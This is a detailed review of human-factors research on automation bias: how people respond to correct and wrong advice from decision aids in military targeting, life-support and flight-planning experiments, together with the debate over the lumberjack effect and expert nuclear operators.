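Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, did count responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. They gave 131 students a similar vehicle task with a 25-second limit and advice that was correct 75 percent of the time. Each student did 100 missions with a simple display and 100 with a more transparent one, which showed more of the reasoning behind the advice. The simple display showed only how important each quality was. The transparent display also showed which vehicle the software considered better on each quality and graphed how it had calculated the scores.

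With the transparent display, students accepted correct advice more often (p < .001), decided faster and reported a lower workload. They did not reject wrong advice any more often (F < 1).

The researchers also reported that students became better at telling correct from incorrect advice and more biased towards agreeing with it. Both statements can be true because of how the two measures work. If *H* is the share of correct recommendations that people accept, *F* is the share of wrong ones they accept, and *z* converts each share to a position on the normal curve, then

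sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A more negative *c* means a stronger tendency to agree. Suppose that people accept 85 percent of correct recommendations and 30 percent of wrong ones with the simple display, and that the transparent display raises the first figure to 92 percent without changing the second. Sensitivity rises from about 1.56 to 1.93, and bias moves from about −0.26 to −0.44. At a reliability of 75 percent, overall accuracy rises from 81 to 86.5 percent, even though people catch no more errors than before.

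Rejecting correct advice is also a mistake, so the gain in routine performance is real. But showing the reasons was partly meant to protect people when the advice is wrong, and this display would not have helped a commander who worries mainly about that.

The design of the transparent display may explain the result. When the software missed a condition, its graph was wrong too, and the display could label the wrong vehicle as better. A student who looked only at the graphs would have found support for the wrong advice. The student had to compare the graphs with the map to discover the mistake.

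An earlier experiment by the same research group had a more encouraging result. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Tatasciore and colleagues report that transparency helped students reject wrong advice in blocks of missions with low reliability, but not in blocks with high reliability. The students knew beforehand which kind of block they would get, so they may have examined the reasons closely only when they expected errors. If so, added information protects people least when they use the aids that a military would be most willing to deploy.

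### Telling people when to doubt the advice

A statement of confidence could, in principle, help an operator decide which recommendations to examine. In the 2024 experiment, about half of the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. Their training defined "highly" as 90 percent and "somewhat" as 60 percent.

The students used the confidence ratings. On missions with lower confidence, they took longer and rejected more of both the wrong and the correct advice. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and students with ratings did no better overall than students without them. The ratings did not make the transparent display more useful either.

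In McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, pilots benefited from updates on the system's confidence. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that low-confidence output in that experiment was correct only 25 percent of the time, so a pilot could do well by doing the opposite. When low-confidence advice is correct 60 percent of the time, rejecting all of it would reduce accuracy. The rating can then help only if it leads people to check the advice and they can tell from the other information whether it is right.

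### Showing the situation or explaining the advice

The software in the vehicle experiments followed rules that the students had also learned, so it could show each step of its calculation. A machine-learning model may have no comparable steps to show, so designers usually add an explanation of its output instead. This approach has had limited success, which *Beyond Recommendations* attributes to people not engaging with the explanations. The paper also notes that users struggle to combine a recommendation with what they know about the wider situation, as the Tomahawk students did.

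In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) compared adding contextual information to an AI's recommendations with adding an explanation. The 180 participants, recruited online, planned a trajectory for entry, descent and landing with the AI's help. The contextual information was data about the decision environment that the AI had used, and the explanation was a sentence naming two or three factors behind its recommendation. One group saw only the contextual information, another saw only the explanation, a third saw both, and a baseline group saw neither.

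The context and the explanation led to similar agreement on final decisions and raised mental demand equally. But participants with context over-relied on the recommender less often and were better at identifying the conditions in which it made errors. The explanation always supported the recommendation, even when it was wrong. In those cases, the factors it listed were ambiguous or contradicted the recommendation, so participants could find the mistake only by noticing that the reasons were poor. With the context, participants could form their own view and compare it with the recommendation.

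This result is less secure because the participants did not all take part in one experiment. The baseline and context data came from earlier studies, and Srivastava and Feigh added the groups with explanations later, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The recommender also seems to have followed a written heuristic rather than a trained model. No group had the context without a recommendation.

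No published experiment appears to have compared information alone with a machine-learning recommendation in a military task. Claims that explanations will make such recommendations safe for targeting therefore depend on studies of simpler aids, civilian tasks or both.

### Why the results differ

Added information is more likely to help if it exposes the particular mistake in the recommendation. Rovira and colleagues showed participants conditions that could make the advice unreliable, which reduced the harm from wrong advice. The graphs in the 2024 experiment came from the same calculation as the advice, so they repeated its errors. In the Tomahawk experiment, the matrix was accurate but did not contain the intelligence that made the ranking wrong.

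In the artillery example, printing Centre's outdated ammunition count beside the recommendation would only make the advice look better supported. Printing the time of the last count, or each battery's newest radio message, could help the officer notice that the count is out of date. Either would take only a moment to read, unlike the full data for all nine pairs.

The time available matters too. Three more seconds make little difference when people have 60 and finish in under 20, as the students did in 2025, but they would take up nearly a third of the time allowed in the sensor-to-shooter version with a ten-second limit. Tatasciore and Loft tested transparent displays under time pressure in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, people with the more transparent display again distinguished better between correct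 and incorrect advice, mostly because they accepted more of the correct advice. A hurried operator can use a graph to confirm a recommendation at a glance, but has to go back to the raw data to find an error in the recommendation.

The order in which operators see the information and the recommendation could also matter. When the recommendation is on the screen from the start, an operator may read everything else with that answer in mind. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a procedure in which people made an assessment and then had a final opportunity to change it to match the recommender's. Contextual information improved the joint performance of the people and the recommender, whether or not the recommender was accurate, and appeared to protect people from relying on the recommender too much. However, this result does not isolate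 the effect of making an assessment first. A study that did so would give two groups the same information and advice, but let only one group see the advice before choosing.

The officer could compare the pairs unaided and then see the software's recommendation as a second opinion. Even if this turned out to be safer, it would lose most of the speed that makes recommendations attractive. An officer with 60 seconds to order an engagement might have time for it, but one with ten seconds probably would not.

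## Why a wrong recommendation costs more than wrong information

An officer who accepts "Centre on rocket battery" could have found the radio message about Centre's ammunition. A recommendation might make the officer less likely to catch the mistake in four ways. The officer may look at less of the raw data, or may read the message but give it too little weight. The officer may also skip a judgement that would have revealed the mistake, such as which batteries are ready to fire. Finally, the officer may know less about the battle, because people tend to remember answers they worked out themselves better than answers they were given.

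All four explanations predict more errors when the advice is wrong, so researchers can't distinguish them by measuring accuracy alone. They also have to record what people opened, how long they looked at it and what they could report afterwards.

| Explanation | What researchers would see when people follow wrong advice | What should reduce the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Less looking | They left some of the relevant data unopened | Making people open the data |
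| Too little weight | They can report the contradiction but followed the advice anyway | Experience of the aid's mistakes |
| Skipped judgements | They opened the data but never compared the options | Having people compare the options before they see the advice |
| Weaker memory | They do worse later, when the data are gone and they have to rely on what they know | Having people work out some answers themselves |

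Automation bias can also occur with information aids, so the first two explanations account for the extra harm from a wrong recommendation only if recommendations make such failures more common. Skipped judgements are more specific to recommendations, because people choosing from a table of pairs have to compare them to choose sensibly.

### A wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people checked before they accepted a wrong diagnosis. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm signalled a fault, they had to diagnose the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair. They also had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an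 icon whenever it appeared. Tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the researchers could see which ones each student had opened.

The students worked in four groups of 14. One group had no aid, another received a diagnosis of each fault, and a third also received a list of actions to take. For the last group, the software also carried out those actions once the student confirmed them.

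Students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. The aids were available in the middle three blocks and diagnosed all 18 of those faults correctly. An extra fault came at the end of the fourth block, and the aids diagnosed it wrongly. The researchers had told students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis.

When the aid's diagnoses were correct, the aided students got nearly 100 percent of the faults right, compared with 91 percent for the unaided group. When the aid's diagnosis was wrong, it was followed by six of the 14 students who had only the diagnosis (42.9 percent), seven of the 14 who also had the list of actions (50 percent), and five of the 14 who had the most automated aid (35.7 percent). Of the 14 unaided students, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

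The wrong diagnosis clearly did harm, but the harm did not grow with the degree of automation. This is only weak evidence against the proposal that harm rises sharply once an aid moves from analysing a situation to selecting an action. All three aids gave the same wrong diagnosis, and the diagnosis determined which repair to order, so even the least automated aid in effect pointed students to the wrong repair. The further advice was about how to control the system during the repair. The icing experiment had a similar problem. A better test would include an aid that only gathered the readings and sometimes showed a false one.

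The groups were also small. For six errors among 14 students, the 95 percent confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 18 to 71 percent, so the experiment could easily have missed a 20-percentage-point difference between aids.

### Checking everything and missing the error

While the aid was correct, students opened on average 93.5 percent of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis. Over time they stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which saved effort without making the check less complete. To check for some faults, they also had to operate a control and watch how the system responded. For these faults, students with the most automated aid skipped significantly more necessary steps than the other two groups, mostly by not operating the control.

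Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped part of the check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis, so incomplete checking can't explain most of the errors.

Students who caught the aid's error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was correct, but students who missed it did not. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the readings without taking them in. Noticing the contradiction and then deciding to trust the aid would probably have taken some extra time.

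The second experiment tested this idea with 88 students, all using the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and a questionnaire asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Eleven students had followed the diagnosis. Six had not finished checking it. The other five had opened every reading they needed, but only one could report that the readings contradicted the diagnosis. Three of the other four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, but it had been much lower. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had needed.

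Judging by these results, people seldom follow wrong advice after knowingly dismissing the evidence against it. But the questionnaire came after the decision, so it may have missed cases in which a student noticed the low flow, dismissed it, and then reported the value that fitted the accepted diagnosis. Having students write down each reading as they opened it would help show whether this happened, but it would also make them pay more attention to the readings.

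Across the two experiments, 29 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened all the readings they needed. Incomplete checking played a larger part in other experiments. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier experiments with a similar task in which 21 to 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, mostly without checking it properly. In a related experiment by the same researchers, seven of 16 rested students followed a wrong diagnosis. They had opened 61.5 percent of the readings they needed, while the nine who rejected it had opened them all. Only one of 16 students who had been awake for more than 20 hours made the same error. The tired students had checked more, perhaps because they did not trust themselves to stay alert.

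Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, offers a way to connect these results. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of it, complacency and most automation bias both come from how people direct their attention when they have automated help, which depends on the person, the situation and the automation. On this account, someone who leaves a reading unopened and someone who opens it without taking it in have both withdrawn attention from the raw data. If so, a log of button presses will show only the first lapse, and forcing people to open the data may only lead more of them to look at it carelessly.

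Experiencing a mistake seems to help more. In the second experiment, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session. Only two of these 44 students followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen no earlier mistake (p < .03). Among students who worked through the longer session, those who had seen an early mistake opened 97.4 percent of the readings they needed, while the others opened 92.0 percent. Those who had seen the early mistake kept checking this carefully even as their trust in the aid recovered.

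### Judgements that a recommendation lets people skip

An experiment on flight planning gives clearer evidence that a recommendation changes how people reason. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues gave 30 airline pilots one of three versions of a tool for changing a route in flight, with ten pilots using each version. In the first, pilots drew their own routes and the computer calculated the consequences, such as fuel use and arrival time. In the second, they could also ask the computer for a route that met limits they had set on turbulence and precipitation. The third showed a computer-generated route automatically.

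In one scenario, a storm blocked the planned route, and the computer's alternative passed close to the storm's northern side. In each group that could get a recommendation, nine of the ten pilots took that route. Of the ten pilots who drew their own routes, two chose the same one and six stayed farther from the storm.

The pilots had looked at much the same weather maps. In each group, at least eight of ten had opened the map of weather fronts and at least nine had opened the radar map. But those who drew a route had to build it one leg at a time. At one point they had to choose between turning toward the destination and continuing north, using a map that showed how close the turn would bring them to the storm. Several then considered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots with a recommendation looked at the whole route on a national map and judged it acceptable without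 facing that choice. Skipping that judgement can explain the difference, which can't easily be explained by how much they looked at the weather maps.

The computer's route was reasonable in this case, so the pilots who took it did not make an error. But Smith and colleagues report that one of the three designs led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. With groups of ten, that could mean four pilots instead of one. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* covers tests of the tool with 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers. It concludes that an early recommendation influences how people assess the situation and evaluate the alternatives.

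Having to work out the route also led to mistakes. In another scenario, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south of a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel than going north. Of the 20 pilots who could get a recommendation, 19 went north.

Skipped judgements could also explain the errors with the ranked list in the 2007 sensor-to-shooter experiment, since participants could take the top pair without comparing it with the rest. If so, people who must choose a pair before seeing the advice should make fewer errors than people who see the advice first. A test would need to give both groups the same time with the data, because extra time alone might reduce errors.

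### Memory and the return to manual control

Poor memory is unlikely to cause errors in a ten-second targeting trial, because the units stay on the map and the next trial uses a new map. If people learn less when software supplies the answers, the effect should appear when the automation stops.

The last block of the life-support experiment tested this by having every student work without an aid. Compared with the first block, students who had used either of the two less automated aids controlled the oxygen level better, and those who had used the most automated aid controlled it slightly worse. The difference between these changes was significant only when Manzey and colleagues combined the two less automated groups (F(1, 38) = 4.46, p < .05), and they describe the evidence as weak.

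Practice is probably a better explanation than memory. For three blocks, the most automated aid had carried out the control actions for its users, while the other students had done them by hand. All three aids had also supplied the diagnoses, yet students in all three groups diagnosed faults faster in the last block than in the first, and just as accurately. If receiving an answer had kept them from learning, their diagnoses should have been worse too. This result covers only a few hours of work, and skills may fade more over months of relying on an aid.

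In an earlier experiment on nearly the same task, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found the opposite. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, participants with the most automated aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and did better after the automation failed. But that aid waited for a fixed period before acting so that participants could veto the action, which meant that accepting a diagnosis quickly saved no time. In the 2012 experiment, students could confirm at once, and those with the most automated aid sent the correct repair order in 20.9 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds in the other aided groups. A fixed waiting period might therefore encourage people to check, but it would also remove much of the speed that makes a recommendation useful.

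### How reliable a recommendation has to be

Knowing why people follow wrong advice does not tell a designer whether to provide a recommendation. That depends on how much the recommendation gains when it is right, how much it loses when it is wrong, and how often each happens. Let *g* be the number of percentage points by which it beats an information aid when both are right, and *c* the number by which it falls behind when both are wrong. If both aids have reliability *r*, the recommendation's average lead is

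*rg* − (1 − *r*)*c*.

The recommendation therefore pays when

*r* > *c*/(*g* + *c*).

Suppose, with new invented figures, that officers choose correctly 95 percent of the time with a correct recommendation and 90 percent with correct information. When the aids are wrong, the figures are 50 and 80 percent. Then *g* is 5, *c* is 30, and the break-even reliability is 30/35, or about 86 percent. At a reliability of 90 percent, officers choose correctly 90.5 percent of the time with the recommendation and 89 percent with the information.

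This assumes that *c* stays the same as the aid improves. In the 2007 experiment, however, wrong advice seemed to do more harm when the decision aids were more reliable. If officers trust the 90 percent reliable aid so much that their accuracy with wrong advice falls from 50 to 35 percent, their average accuracy with the recommendation aid drops to 89 percent, the same as with the information aid.

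Greater reliance should have a benefit too, because people who follow the aid more often will also follow more of its correct advice. In the simple model of reliance applied earlier to the sensor-to-shooter task, where *u* is the share of decisions on which people follow the aid without thinking and *s* is their accuracy on the rest, average accuracy is

*ur* + (1 − *u*)*s*.

In this model, if accuracy with wrong advice falls from 50 to 35 percent, accuracy with correct advice rises from 95 to 96.5 percent. The recommendation still leads by about 1.4 points. More reliance lowers average accuracy only if the officer's own answers are right more often than the aid's. In this example the officer and the aid are almost equally accurate, so following the aid more often changes average accuracy little.

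It is also unclear whether people are more likely to follow a wrong recommendation from an aid with a longer record of success. In the second life-support experiment, among students who had seen no earlier mistake, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20 correct ones. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. However, an operator might see far more than 20 correct diagnoses in months of service.

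Time matters as well as accuracy. If the time saved by the recommendation is worth *v* percentage points of accuracy, whether the advice is right or wrong, the condition becomes

*r* > (*c* − *v*)/(*g* + *c*).

If *v* is two points, the break-even reliability in the example falls from 86 to 80 percent. *v* may be close to zero for a missile controller with ten minutes to decide, but large for an officer whose target is about to move out of range.

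The errors may also differ in severity. An officer who makes a mistake when the recommendation is right may often choose the second-best pair, but following a recommendation that is wrong because of a false position could mean firing at the wrong place. If errors on wrong-advice trials are *k* times as serious as other errors, *kc* replaces *c*. At *k* = 3, the break-even reliability is 90/95, or about 95 percent, if speed has no value, and about 93 percent if speed is worth the same two points.

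In practice, *c* is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because a reliable aid seldom fails. In the example, the break-even reliability would be 75 percent if *c* were 15 and 90 percent if *c* were 45. An experiment with a few dozen participants, each given one wrong recommendation, may not be able to distinguish between these two values of *c*.

The first life-support experiment provides figures for a rough estimate, although it compared having an aid with having none. Correct diagnoses raised students' accuracy by about nine points, and the wrong one lowered it by about 36. At those rates, an aid would have to be right about 80 percent of the time to avoid lowering average accuracy. The aids were right on 18 of 19 faults, so they raised accuracy on average, even though nearly half the students followed the one wrong diagnosis.

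### When a filter removes the right option

When an information aid fails, it is safer than a recommendation aid only if the operator can still find the right answer. By comparing the options in a table, the operator can catch a false number or a poor choice among them, but cannot discover an option that the table omits.

In the artillery example, suppose the software has an old position for Centre and wrongly calculates that all three enemy units are beyond Centre's range. If the table leaves out pairs that are beyond range, the officer sees six pairs instead of nine. The officer may carefully choose the best of the six, but the best of the nine may have been one of Centre's. Every number in the table is correct, and the officer may have no reason to think about Centre. A wrong recommendation would at least name a pair the officer could check.

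For errors like this, *c* can be negative. Suppose officers find the right pair 10 percent of the time when the filter has removed it, but 50 percent of the time when a recommendation is wrong. If they also do better with the recommendation when the aids are right, the recommendation would be the better aid at any reliability.

A recommendation can also depend on a filter that the operator never thinks about. In another flight-planning scenario, thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area. The computer routed the flight between two large storms when the limits were set to no turbulence and no precipitation, but farther west when they allowed light turbulence and light precipitation. The automatic version applied the stricter limits, so its users saw only the route between the storms, which the researchers considered a poor choice. To find the western route, users had to change the limits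 or draw it themselves.

People do not always notice that something relevant is missing. In the scenario where some of the professional pilots took the slower southern route, three of those who drew their own routes never opened the wind map, although it was available, and so did not realise they would face strong headwinds. An operator is even less likely to notice that an option is missing when the software has hidden it.

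Published accounts of the sensor-to-shooter and Tomahawk experiments do not describe a test in which an information aid removed the correct option, so the results can't show that filtering is safer than recommending. The risk of removing the correct option matters most for designs like Cummings and Guerlain's, which leave the search for candidates to software.

When there are nine pairs, a designer can reduce the risk by greying out the excluded ones and showing the reason, such as "out of range, position 40 minutes old". A controller can't review every exclusion among 128 missiles, but the display could still show how many the software excluded for each reason. A controller who expected 20 candidates and saw three would then know where to start looking.

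## Pooled results and the dispute over expert operators

Experiments with nine or 14 people in a group are too small to measure precisely how much harm a wrong recommendation does, but pooling their results can help. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments and found that people with more automation did better while it worked but worse after it failed. They called this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, dispute that the effect holds for experts doing realistic work.

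The two sides argue about "automation failure" in general. Neither the pooled averages nor the nuclear experiment provides much evidence about wrong recommendations in particular.

### Turning significant differences into ranks

The 18 experiments used different performance measures, from the time needed to identify a fault to the share of correct decisions, and few reported effect sizes. Onnasch and colleagues therefore used only the order of the conditions within each experiment. They ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with no aid always at rank 0 and higher ranks for aids that supported a later stage, did more of a given stage, or both. They then ranked the same conditions by performance, giving two conditions different ranks only if they differed significantly (p < .05).

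In an invented example, an experiment compares no aid, an information table and a single recommendation. Participants do significantly better with the recommendation than in the other two conditions, which do not differ significantly from each other.

| Condition | Correct decisions | Rank by automation | Rank by performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80% | 0 | 1.5 |
| Information table | 83% | 1 | 1.5 |
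| Single recommendation | 95% | 2 | 3 |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for the same order. It compares the conditions two at a time. If *C* pairs are in the same order in both rankings, *D* pairs are in opposite orders, and *T* of the *N* pairs are tied on performance, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*N*(*N* − *T*)).

Here the recommendation outperforms both other conditions, as predicted from its rank, and the other two are tied. Tau is therefore 2/√(3 × 2), or about .82. If all three conditions had differed significantly in the predicted order, tau would have been 1.

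Tau measures how consistently performance rises with automation, but not by how much. It would have been the same if participants had scored 96 or 99 percent with the recommendation, so designers cannot use it to work out how reliable a recommendation has to be. Small experiments also produce more ties because they often miss real differences, so a tau of 0 may only mean that there were too few participants. Onnasch and colleagues averaged the values without giving larger experiments more weight.

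The ranking by automation also assumes that each level keeps the functions of the level below and adds to them. Cummings and Mitchell's drone-scheduling displays fit this assumption poorly, because the version that fired automatically did not give the recommendations that the version ranked below it gave.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | < .001 |
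| Routine performance on a secondary task | 8 | +.29 | .04 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | .06 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | .03 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .05 |

The benefit for routine performance is clear, but the costs are less certain because they were tested with one-tailed tests, which detect an effect only in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed tests would give p-values of about .06 for return-to-manual performance and .10 for situation awareness.

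All but four of the experiments tested students. Three of those four tested experts, and the other tested Air Force personnel who were new to the task. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but with so few experiments on experts, they could easily have missed a difference.

### Two experiments behind the −.90

Onnasch and colleagues also looked separately at six experiments that compared aids for analysing information with aids for selecting or carrying out an action. The average tau in these experiments was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. They concluded that automation is most likely to have negative effects when it moves from analysing information to selecting actions. They reasoned that people who choose actions themselves understand the situation better, and so cope better when the automation stops.

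A tau of −.90 looks like very strong evidence for this boundary, but only two of the six experiments have a value for return-to-manual performance. They are the life-support experiment of Manzey and colleagues, at −.816, and a 2011 experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, at −1. Their average is −.91, so the published figure appears to rest on these two alone. Both came from the same Berlin research group, and neither was a targeting task. (The six values for routine performance average +.74, not +.68, so the published averages do not exactly match the individual values.)

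The life-support result does not fit the proposed boundary well either. After the automation stopped, only the students whose aid had carried out the actions did worse than the other aided students, and the evidence for that was weak. This pattern, with two groups tied and a third doing worse, gives a tau of exactly −.816. Performance therefore seems to have dropped when the software began to carry out actions, not when it began to recommend them.

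The −1 may also look stronger than it is. Every value for the 2011 experiment is 0, 1 or −1, as would happen if the experiment compared only two conditions. In that case any significant drop, however small, scores −1.

A loss of skill among people whose software had been doing their work is also weak evidence about targeting aids that leave the choice to the operator.

### Wrong advice in the pooled data

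When a participant followed wrong advice, Onnasch and colleagues counted the error as a loss of situation awareness, not as poor return-to-manual performance, because the participant had not realised that the automation was mistaken. They averaged such errors with direct measures of situation awareness, such as questions about the state of the system.

This coding assumes the cause of the error. An officer who knows that Centre has only a few rounds left, but misjudges how many the target needs, may follow a wrong recommendation despite good awareness of the situation. Under this coding, the −.34 and −.90 also do not measure how people respond to bad advice, although "performance when automation fails" can easily be read that way.

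The situation-awareness average also omits the targeting results on wrong advice. The 2007 sensor-to-shooter experiment contributed a tau of +.84 for routine performance, +.71 for the secondary task and −.33 for workload. It contributed no value for situation awareness, even though accuracy fell sharply when the aid's recommendations were wrong. The aircraft-identification and icing experiments contributed values only for routine performance. These three experiments made the most direct comparisons of wrong information with wrong recommendations, but none of the pooled averages include the results of those comparisons.

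Three of the six boundary-crossing experiments have a value for situation awareness: 0 for drone scheduling, 0 for the 2011 experiment and −.71 for the life-support experiment. The ranking method gives −.71 when an unaided group does better than three aided groups that do not differ from one another. The life-support students' responses to the wrong diagnosis match this pattern, so the value reflects the difference between having an aid and having none, not the difference between information and recommendations.

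In the 2007 experiment, the routine value below 1 suggests that not every step up in automation brought a significant gain. The value of +.71 means that participants tended to do better on the secondary task when the targeting aid was more automated. This would happen if they gave the secondary task time they could have spent checking the aid's advice.

### Licensed operators and a stuck valve

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect using data from an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The experiment, run in 2002 at the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, had not been designed to test this effect.

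Eight crews of three worked through four scenarios. In one they followed the operating procedures by hand, and in the others they used three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system. The researchers randomly assigned the scenarios to these four conditions.

Skraaning and Jamieson describe the scenarios in a 2024 rejoinder to their critics. For about half an hour, the crew tested the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, so the software could not go on to the next step. The crew was supposed to close off the stuck valve with a block valve. Then a disturbance, such as a leak or a failed pump, activated the relief system. With the valve still open, the plant could cool too quickly and lose coolant. In the last phase, the reactor shut down automatically, which activated the relief system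 again.

The researchers measured response time, task performance, workload and situation awareness. To measure situation awareness, they asked operators to rate the importance of several process readings after each scenario, then counted how often the ratings agreed with those of plant experts.

The degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, task performance or workload. Situation awareness rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) gives the overall effect on situation awareness as F(3, 63) = 2.68, p = .05. The rejoinder reports a linear increase (p = .01) that accounts for 30 percent of the variation. That figure must refer to the linear trend, because the overall effect accounts for only about 11 percent.

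The 2018 presentation also covers an earlier experiment in a simulator of the French utility EDF, which found only the benefit side of the trade-off. More automated procedures made routine work more efficient (F(2, 10) = 6.80, p < .014), but automation had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. The degrees of freedom suggest that only six people took part. They worked alone and did not have to use the software. The presentation describes them as licensed operators in one place and mostly engineers in another, so the experiment is weak evidence about experts.

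From these results and a few by other researchers, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers of complex systems should not rely on the lumberjack effect.

### How strong is the null result?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment could not support such a strong conclusion. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall* and kept the conclusion. Four years later, the situation-awareness researcher Mica Endsley raised several of the same criticisms in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*.

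The Halden experiment could test whether automation made the response to the valve worse. It did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether crews gained something in normal operation that they then lost.

The number of crews also limits the effects that the study could detect. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of reaching significance only if the true difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations of the crews' difference scores. Smaller effects could matter in a nuclear plant or a fire-control centre. Jamieson and Skraaning repeated the analysis with two more scenarios from the same series of experiments and still found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They put the statistical power of this analysis at .94. This is their best answer to the criticism, but power depends on the assumed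 effect size, which the rejoinder does not give. Shayne Loft, who worked on the uninhabited-vehicle experiments, recommended Bayesian statistics, which can weigh the evidence for no effect. Skraaning and Jamieson worried that the result would depend too much on the researcher's prior beliefs.

All four scenarios involved a stuck relief valve, so the crews might have learned to expect it. Skraaning and Jamieson respond that the crews did not simply repeat a known solution. Some never found the block valve, and others used it at very different points. This variation makes it less likely that all the crews did too well for a difference to appear. But it also makes an effect of automation harder to detect.

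The situation-awareness result is the hardest to interpret. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator may know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. Ratings of importance could therefore reflect general knowledge of the plant more than awareness of its current state. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the valve mattered throughout the scenario, so operators had to keep track of it. They add that the questionnaire was developed from an eye-tracking measure, which correlated with a standard test of situation awareness in two studies (r = −.52 and −.53). These correlations support the eye-tracking measure more than the questionnaire. Crews with higher questionnaire scores under more automation did not deal with the valve significantly faster or better.

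By contrast, the operators themselves reported more difficulty carrying out procedures as automation increased (F(3, 63) = 5.12). Wickens and colleagues thought this deserved more weight, because the questions dealt directly with being "out of the loop", or losing touch with what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson suggest that the operators may have disliked or been unused to the new software. Both readings are plausible, but neither shows how well the operators would have caught an error in the software.

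Skraaning and Jamieson's objection is stronger against a universal claim than against a claim about averages. They treat the lumberjack effect as a prediction for any kind of work, so its absence in realistic settings counts against it. Even in the pooled data, four of the nine experiments with a return-to-manual value showed no drop as automation increased. A designer would need to know when the effect occurs, and the meta-analysis was too small to show that.

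### What counts as a failure?

Wickens and colleagues' most important objection for targeting aids is that the automation in the nuclear experiment, a procedure system, worked as intended. The stuck valve was part of the plant. They argue that testing the lumberjack effect would require the system itself to become unavailable or make a mistake, such as suggesting a wrong step. Working software that helps people manage faults might well improve how they manage them.

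In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that such definitions can be too narrow. They examined three aviation events in which the trouble was more complicated than a broken device, and drew up a classification of failures. The table applies their classification to the invented artillery case.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Artillery example |
|---|---|---|
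| Elementary | The automation loses a function through faulty hardware, programming or power | The recommendation disappears from the screen |
| Systemic | The automation runs normally on bad data, or in conditions it was not designed for | The aid recommends Centre because its ammunition count is old |
| Interaction breakdown | The operator cannot tell what the automation is doing | The list has switched from ranking by merit to ranking by speed, with no sign on the screen |
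| Human or organisational slip | People misuse or misunderstand the automation, for instance after poor training | Nobody has told the officer that the aid ignores radio reports |

Skraaning and Jamieson place the last type outside failures caused by automation, and some commentators objected that it could lead investigators to blame operators for poor design. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) proposed a complementary classification in *Framing Automation and Human Error*. They note that operators see any loss of support or erroneous behaviour as a failure of the automation, whatever the technical cause.

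Whether the software or its data caused a wrong recommendation matters little to the officer but more to an experimenter, because the cause determines whether the officer could catch the error from the data on the screen, from the message log or, as in the Tomahawk experiment, only from a briefing.

Experiments seldom include failures of this systemic type. The rejoinder cites a review by Kanaan and Donmez, who could place 93 studies of automated driving in the classification. Only two involved a systemic failure. Most had the automation enter an unexpected mode.

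Loft raised a related problem with most laboratory experiments, including his own. The automation fails on a fixed share of trials chosen at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when to expect a failure. In aviation and defence, he observed, reliability depends on the circumstances, and experienced operators learn to predict when they will have to step in.

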